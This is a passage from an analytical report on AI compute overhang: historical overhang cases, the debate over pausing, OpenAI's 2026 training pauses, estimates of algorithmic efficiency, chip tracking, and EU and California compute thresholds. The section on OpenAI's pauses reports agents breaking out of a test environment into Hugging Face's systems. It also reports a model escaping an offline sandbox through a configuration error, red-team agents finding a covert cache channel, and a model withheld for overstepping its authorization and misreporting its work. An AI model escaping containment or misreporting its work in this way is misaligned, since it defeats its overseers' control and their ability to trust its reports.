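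k is probably close to 1 for a short pause that affects only the largest runs, because chip orders, staff and revenue would barely change. It should fall as the pause gets longer and broader. The very large jumps in the table's right-hand column need both a long pause and nearly full recovery, but a longer pause makes that recovery less likely.

### A search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for this pattern in history. The researcher examined several hundred graphs from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' own collection has 21 case studies of technological progress.

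The researcher looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend, and investigated the causes of each. A case counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the later growth. The researcher also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

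The historical cases did not show a pause leading to a jump fully back to the earlier trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines kept improving and engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, almost reaching the old trend. This looks like an overhang. But even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and if the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

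Optical fibre capacity paused and then returned to its trend, but the pause came from a technical difficulty rather than a shortage. The fourth generation of the technology needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed when existing designs reached their limits and sped up when physicists found better ones.

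Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a more direct test of a ban. Industry in general became more efficient during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American production could have suddenly become cheaper when the ban ended. The researcher found no usable cost data for the period. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in cost.

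Nuclear power is an example of what experts expect when a restriction ends. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They don't predict that costs would fall much further, to where they would be if the earlier trend had continued.

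AI Impacts' researcher offers several explanations for the lack of examples, but calls them speculative. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, because the people with the power to pass one are still there when it comes up for renewal, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. When a ban does end, some restrictions usually remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced it with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban also discourages investors and students, and students are slower to return. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for chips, its main input. AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPU chips, whereas fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

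This is useful evidence against expecting a jump by default, but it is weaker than the figure of several hundred graphs suggests. Only technologies that an outside force stopped and then released can test the idea, and the collections seem to contain very few of them. Among the cases described in detail, only land speed records had both an external pause and good data, and they did show rapid catch-up. AI may also differ from most technologies in how quickly money can buy more of the main input. Anthropic gained 220,000 GPUs within about a month, while a jet engine was on sale for five years before it was used for the land speed record.

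### The dispute over pausing

The August 2023 LessWrong essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful on balance. It treats delay as the direct effect of a pause and a later jump as a side effect. Its rule of thumb is that side effects sometimes outweigh direct effects, but anyone who claims this should have to show it.

The author thinks the claim that a pause leads to a later jump depends on developers recovering very quickly afterwards. People who worry about an overhang want researchers to have plenty of time with increasingly powerful models, so they can learn how to align them, meaning to make them reliably do what people intend. But many of these people expect the last stretch before superhuman AI to take only a couple of years. A pause would take away much of that time only if developers used up the stored compute within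 months, or a year at most. The author doubts that they could, because a pause would reduce investment in chip research, chip production, algorithms and engineering tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence, so more chips would not let developers skip it.

A commenter replied with an estimate for a three-year pause. Better chips would let the same money buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and developers would be willing to spend eight times as much. Multiplied together, these give a jump of about 32,000-fold, which corresponds to g = 32, t = 3 and k = 1 in the formula above. If developers recovered only half of the lost growth, the jump would be 181-fold.

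The estimate looks much too high even with full recovery. According to the figures given earlier, compute per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold in three years. The commenter's first factor of 64 is about right for hardware and spending combined, since growth of fourfold a year for three years gives 64. The extra factor of eight therefore counts spending twice. Algorithms improving threefold a year would add a factor of 27, but if the pause limited only the largest runs, most of that gain would reach the public during the pause, in smaller models. The jump at the end would then be roughly 64-fold at k = 1 and eightfold at k = 0.5, plus any gains from methods that work better at scale. Even an eightfold jump equals about 18 months of normal growth in training compute.

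The essay's author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sudden jump, because it suggested that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying. Commenters answered that physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories, that Nvidia profited from restricting supply, and that Nvidia also sold chips for video games. They added that demand for running existing models would keep growing.

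The point about video games is weaker now that data centres dominate Nvidia's sales, but the one about existing models is much stronger. Anthropic's customers used up new capacity within months in 2026, and there is little reason to think they would have stopped doing so if Anthropic had paused its training.

Another commenter accepted the author's reasoning for pausing all AI research but considered such a pause unrealistic. This commenter thought that limiting only the largest runs would keep about 90% of the overhang problem, because chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before. It would also let newer companies catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be racing when the limit ended. A third commenter preferred to delay chip factories, because if a large factory opens five years late, software can't make up the lost time nearly as fast. In the formula, this lowers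 k because fewer chips are available for the recovery.

These replies make a fairly good case that a limited pause would be followed by some jump, but they don't show that the pause would do more harm than good. That also depends on how much people can learn about dangerous AI from weaker models, which compute figures don't measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, they call racing ahead suicidal because they think nobody is close to knowing how to align such a system. They argue that training more AIs as early as possible would not solve that problem.

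Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that racing ahead would keep change gradual. The argument they oppose is that if the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's computers, no breakthrough can suddenly create thousands of fast copies. They reply that such an AI might be clever enough to design much better algorithms and chips, and thousands of fast copies could soon follow. They think there is plenty of room for gains in efficiency, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human body about as much as a large light bulb. And if training needs far more hardware than running the finished model, the training chips are free to run copies as soon as training ends.

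The calculation for Colossus 1 supports the last point. The point about self-improvement is more speculative because it depends on how much AI researchers can achieve with a fixed supply of chips. But both points reveal a gap in Altman's argument, because using all the available hardware today prevents a later jump from idle chips but not one from better algorithms.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which in their view exposed the argument as an excuse. His conduct is a good reason to doubt that fear of an overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is correct. A defender of the argument could also say that new chips do not create an overhang if developers use them as soon as they arrive.

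### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

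For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. The company had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

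The second pause began on 20 September. By then OpenAI was training its most advanced models in an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages with no live connection. One model found a way out through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and had teams of its own agents attack its defences, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The agents found previously unknown software flaws and a way to pass messages through a processor's cache. Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

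| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It pauses frontier training again |
| Late September | It holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes frontier training |
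| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August pause was more like a limit on the largest runs than a ban on research. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Fortune reported that in mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company had started counting. The delayed run may have freed chips for these experiments, or better agents may have made them easier to set up.

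Less than a week after the large run restarted, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the restarted run was for later versions of Astra. The released model came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, on more than 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had therefore mostly achieved the gain before the restart, though an outside observer could easily have mistaken it for a catch-up jump.

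### The model that OpenAI held back

*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, would not come out as planned. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is a clear example of progress hidden in an unreleased model, but more chips would not have led to its release.

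GPT-6.2 Astra appeared eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a lot of progress had built up behind the pauses and the cancelled release, the improvement might be unusually large. The reported gains are mixed. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. On a science benchmark, it gained 9% and cost a third less. On GDPval v2, which tests office work, it gained 6.2% and produced 22% fewer tokens.

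Second Thoughts estimates that US laboratories cut the cost of a given capability tenfold a year, which implies a 1.6-fold cut in eleven weeks. The saving is well above that on Agents' Last Exam and close to it on the science benchmark. These figures cover only a few tests, which OpenAI apparently chose. No scores have been published for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement already existed in September and how much came after training resumed.

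### Why these pauses can't settle the question

The pauses were far too short to produce a visible jump. If training compute grows fourfold a year and recovers fully after a pause, a two-week pause would lead to a 5% jump in compute, and an 11-day pause to a 4% jump. If OpenAI had held back its largest run for six weeks, the jump would still have been only 17%. The difference between k = 0 and k = 1 is therefore much smaller than the usual differences between successive model releases.

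The pauses were also too short to affect the things that determine k. Chip factories did not cancel orders, researchers did not leave for other fields, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Its competitors continued to train models and buy chips. In November OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg, so investors had evidently not lost interest. A two-year pause across the industry would make all of this harder to sustain.

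OpenAI also changed how it trains models, so comparing its progress before and after the pauses wouldn't isolate their effect. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and reserves a substantial amount of compute for attacks on its own defences. It argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This resembles what happened after Asilomar, when a temporary halt ended but stricter rules remained.

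The lasting rules may delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference adds about 20% to the compute that inference uses. If the same overhead applied to all of its compute, the delay would equal about seven weeks of growth at the fourfold annual rate, nearly twice the 25 days of the two pauses combined. The actual delay is shorter because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything, but unlike a pause, the overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

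A better test would need a pause of at least a year or two by most of the leading developers, with good records of their training compute before and after. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Until developers or governments use such tools for a long pause, estimates of k will rest mainly on arguments about chip supply, research and investment.

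## What outside observers can measure

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, no public benchmark score could show whether it was better than the model already on sale. If the best public score stops rising, it could mean that developers lack the chips to use new methods, that they lack the electricity to run their chips, or that progress has stopped. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know how much compute a given capability takes, how many chips are idle, and how far the best internal models are ahead of the released ones.

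### From benchmark scores to algorithmic efficiency

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They started with 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so the team fitted a formula that puts all the models and tests on one scale:

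score = σ(a × (M − D))

M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the tests have many models in common, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and shows the best models improving by about 0.55 a year.

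The next step separates compute from everything else:

M = s × ln C + q

C is training compute, s is how much capability extra compute adds, and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find s, the team needed models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. Their average s was 0.168. The team used that value to calculate q for the other models, which rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year.

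This also suggests that if a hardware freeze kept compute fixed and research continued at its old pace, capability would still rise by roughly 0.3 a year, a little over half the normal 0.55. But estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5, or about a fifth to nine tenths of normal growth.

Most of the uncertainty comes from s, as the results for the separate families show.

| Family used to find s | s | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
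|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Other methods they tried on the same collection of scores gave estimates that differ almost as much. Estimating s from all models with known compute gave a yearly fall of only 2.7-fold, while a single regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold.

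Researchers also compared models of similar capability directly to see how much less compute the later ones used. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold. This method can give unrealistic annual rates when the models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, xAI's flagship model, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If a fivefold saving each month continued for a year, it would multiply to 5^12, or about 244 million.

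Nobody's methods improved that fast. The two models came from different companies, and xAI had probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. The comparison is evidence of the gap between OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025, but it is almost no evidence of how fast either was improving. It is also a small example of hidden efficiency, since anyone who used Grok 4 to judge how much compute that level of capability required would have overestimated it about fivefold.

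Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make methods look more efficient than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why published rates run from 3 to 60

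The best-known estimates differ by a factor of 20.

| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 6× |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16× |
| Scher, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 60× |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold estimate discussed earlier. It treats better methods as if they gave a model more parameters and training text than it has, and assumes that both effects grow exponentially with time. This implies that all laboratories are equally efficient on any given date, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 are counterexamples. The 95% interval on updated data is 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which includes even the 60-fold estimate.

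The two highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Scher took an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels. For each level, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute against release date. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a level falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted more shows a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

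The compute needed to reach one capability level falls 30,000-fold a year. This is partly because the trend line for that level starts with Grok 3, another inefficient xAI model, and about a week later Anthropic released a model at the same level that had used much less compute. Without Grok 3, the compute needed still falls about 3,000-fold a year. A commenter argued that a few such models accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that criticism but still considered the method unreliable. The median is probably the better summary, since one unusual model can't move it far.

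Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly somebody can repeat a known result with less compute. Forecasting the most capable models requires knowing how much a developer already at the frontier would gain from better methods. Catch-up is usually faster because later developers know the result is possible and can learn from the model that achieved it first.

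In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. The Epoch AI essayist cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This cuts training compute more than thirtyfold, but only for someone who already has the teacher. Distillation doesn't help a developer build a model better than any that exists. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate, although companies often don't disclose which models they have distilled. Including distilled models changed the result only from sixfold to fivefold.

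The choice of test also affects how much progress seems to come from better algorithms. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's study of image recognition, points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because older methods can reach it with somewhat more compute. Older methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms then seem to explain nearly everything. Scher's index favours recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, which developers in 2023 had hardly tried to train for.

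Scher's data also include reasoning models at their highest settings, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by extra compute at inference. The 2024 study stops before reasoning training became common, which alone should make its estimate lower.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading, because different quantities can have similar values by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that all give about three- or fourfold a year, but each source estimates a different quantity. One measures training compute, another is Amodei's guess, and the third is inferred from the prices customers pay.

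Progress at the frontier seems most likely to be between threefold and tenfold a year. Tenfold is the Epoch AI essayist's best guess, but at that rate methods would have improved about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The essayist finds that hard to explain from the differences between the two models.

### Two years at each rate

The disagreement grows quickly in a forecast. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in two years to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP.

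| Yearly rate | Improvement after two years | Compute to match today's 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 36 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16× | 256 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

In two years, a run slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3's would be enough at sixfold a year, and a run an eighth the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be enough at 16-fold. If an observer used these rates to estimate how far methods had advanced during a two-year chip freeze, the highest estimate would be 28 times the lowest. That is about 16 months of progress at the worked example's normal growth of 12-fold a year. The 16-fold rate doesn't really belong in that calculation, because much of catch-up progress depends on someone else having trained a larger model first, which wouldn't happen during a freeze.

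Official and academic forecasts fall in different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. Over two years, the first range compounds to 4- to 36-fold and the second to 9- to 3,600-fold. *The Closing Window* warns that fast progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year and calls this conservative. It also cites fourfold growth in training compute and a sixfold estimate for algorithms, which would combine to 24-fold growth.

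A forecast's conclusion can depend on the rate of efficiency growth it assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

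All these estimates use released models, so even an exact rate would miss methods that a laboratory has tested but not yet used. A better measurement would resemble Patel and Han's experiment with public training recipes. Each year a laboratory could train small models with its newest internal recipe and with last year's, at two or three sizes, and publish how much compute the new one saves. Outsiders would then learn about better methods before the large training run, and comparing sizes would give some warning of methods whose advantage grows with scale. No developer does this routinely, and a laboratory that did would show its competitors how far ahead it was.

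### Chips sold, installed, powered and used

A chip that Nvidia has sold may be in a warehouse, installed but without power, or in use by someone other than its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tries to follow chips from sale to use for five leading developers.

An observer who looked only at Google's chip purchases would think its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had about three times as much compute as it did. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It assumes that about 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. DeepMind used roughly 46% of those, or 1.6 million, and the rest served cloud customers, advertising, search and other products.

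| Developer | Main evidence | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own statement of its power capacity | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Chip sales to Google and an estimated share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power capacity | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip sales to Meta and an estimated share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
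| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Company filings and satellite images | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type needs. The result depends on whether 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computers, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely, or the whole building with its cooling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so this estimate is probably about right.

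The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors. By that figure, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at two Amazon sites that Anthropic probably uses, so its total across all sites could exceed a million.

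Satellite images help most when a developer has a few large sites. They show when a building has a roof, a substation and cooling equipment. The amount of cooling limits how much power the chips inside can use. SpaceX reported its capacity for March 2026 but not for the end of 2025. Epoch AI used a model based on satellite images to estimate that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January. Satellite images can't show whether the racks inside are working or who is renting them.

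The top of DeepMind's interval is 2.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to about eight months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI also published these estimates in September 2026, nine months after the date they describe, and compute growing at that rate would have almost tripled by then. The figures count the chips available to a developer but don't measure how well it uses them. If xAI got only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed while others got 40%, that difference is larger than any of the intervals in the table.

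The gap that matters most for hidden progress is between chips sold and chips running, and Epoch AI doesn't measure it. Epoch assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after the sale, and says that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. If a power shortage doubled the real delay, the estimate of running chips would stay the same until someone changed the assumption. No public data separates installed chips waiting for electricity from chips still in boxes.

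Applying the typical delay to every chip can overstate how many are idle, even when the typical delay is correct. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the total number of chips ever sold triples every year, 56% of them are running. An analyst who assumed that every chip waits a year would get 33%.

Growing chip sales are some evidence against a severe blockage, because buyers eventually stop ordering chips they can't install. But buyers may keep ordering for a while to secure a place in the queue, as Amazon apparently did. Better evidence would come from cloud companies reporting how many chips they hold in storage, and from utilities reporting how much electricity each large site draws. Meter readings would also show a new site on the day it started running, rather than in the next quarter's accounts.

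### Models that developers keep to themselves

Developers publish a good deal about how their own staff use AI. OpenAI has reported how much of its research compute goes to coding agents, and Anthropic has reported how much more productive its engineers feel. A sudden rise in such figures could mean that staff have a better model than the public does, or that the company has raised its employees' usage limits. *Efficiency vs Capability* notes that each developer reports different statistics and that nobody knows whether these are the ones that matter. The figures are more useful for following one company over time than for comparing two, and a company can stop publishing them when they become revealing.

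California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model well before customers do. But the law keeps the summaries out of public records. They also cover catastrophic risks, so a model that was much better at ordinary research might hardly appear in them.

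The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training compute. Officials learn from this that a large model exists, but not what it can do. The rule may not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only outside Europe.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could measure the gap most directly. An evaluator inside OpenAI in September could have run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra and published the difference. The scale from *A Rosetta Stone* would convert that difference into months of progress. The ten best released models in that study were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. An internal lead of three months would therefore be unremarkable, but a lead of a year would mean a large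 hidden stock.

Outside testing works only if the developer shows the evaluator its best model and lets the evaluator publish. A visit before each planned release would miss models that the developer never intends to sell. Testing finished models also would not reveal a training method that the developer has tried only at small scale. The evaluator would need to see experimental results to learn about such a method, and developers guard those results more closely than access to a model.

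### Warning signs and false alarms

Four signs would together suggest that a lot of progress is waiting to come out. Each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it could be a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Small models keep getting better while the largest training runs stop growing | Better methods are waiting for chips | Developers are distilling existing large models or training for the tests |
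| The average wait between a chip's sale and its first work gets longer | Chips are waiting for power or buildings | Buyers are taking delivery earlier, or a few old orders are raising the average |
| Evaluators find that internal models are pulling further ahead of released ones | Finished models are waiting for release | The models are unsafe or too expensive, and more chips would not get them released |
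| A large new supply of chips or power has a firm start date | A stock could come out soon | The date slips, or the capacity goes to serving existing models |

A count of idle chips would be a poor substitute for the wait in the second row. If sales growth rises from threefold to fourfold a year and every chip still waits three months, the idle share grows from 24% to 29% without any new shortage. The first sign is the easiest to check with public data, but distillation distorts it most. An observer could reduce that distortion by looking only at small models whose developers document their training data, although this would exclude most of the best small models.

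The last sign, a date when the shortage will ease, matters because accumulated progress can sit unused for years if no new capacity is coming. These dates are sometimes public. For example, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026. An observer who knew that date could investigate beforehand whether Google had unreleased methods or was only short of capacity for its customers.

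Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested a fifth alarm, designed to detect a sudden bend in the capability trend. In simulations where progress doubled in speed and the data were moderately noisy, it usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in more than half under the noisiest conditions. On real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold. This alarm needs scores from released models, so it can go off only after the stored progress has started to appear in those models. Nobody has measured how often the other four would give false alarms.

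## Rules for the end of a shortage

A government that expects hidden progress to emerge suddenly can write rules for it in advance. The main rules now in force in the European Union and California are based on training compute. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips and the length of the run. But the thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, and the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

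### The thresholds in force

| Threshold | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer normally takes on extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| A third of the original model's training compute | EU guidelines | A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties |
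| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | The developer counts as a frontier developer |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* links the 10^23 figure to models with about a billion parameters. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains the rule for modified models.

The most important EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer of a model above it must test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still gives this figure. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).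 The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports.

The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, and so far most of the pressure has been to raise it. In 2025, experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice asked for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

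California's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* states that the department must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California will therefore probably adapt more slowly than the EU if a shortage ends suddenly.

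### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given capability falls a-fold a year, a threshold loses a factor of ten in

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀ a

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it drops from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of ten, the drop takes one year. A developer can then build an equally capable model that the law no longer covers automatically.

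The next table shows what this means in hardware. It starts with a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and assumes a 90-day run on H100s at 40% of their top speed.

| Years from now | FLOP at 3× a year | H100s needed | FLOP at 10× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 | 10^23 | 32 |
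| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 10^22 | 3 |

The last figure is probably too low. Today's large models would not fit in the memory of three chips during training, and methods that work best at large scale save less on small clusters. At the rate of 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, a tenfold drop would take about five years. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would take ten months.

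DeepSeek's models may already show this. V4-Pro used just under 10^25 FLOP in pretraining, so its later training probably took it past the EU line. V4.1-Flash performed about as well after pretraining but used less than half as much compute to get there, so it is below the line unless its later training used more compute than its pretraining. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it has to decide model by model.

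Lowering the threshold would catch V4.1-Flash, along with many older and weaker models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, instead recommends raising it to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited number. Its forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

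A threshold has to rise about fourfold a year to keep up with the largest training runs, but fall threefold to tenfold a year to track a fixed capability. After two years the two thresholds would be 144 to 1,600 times apart, so no single number can track both for long. Erben and colleagues would use other rules for older capabilities that have become cheap, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

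### Thresholds during a freeze and a jump

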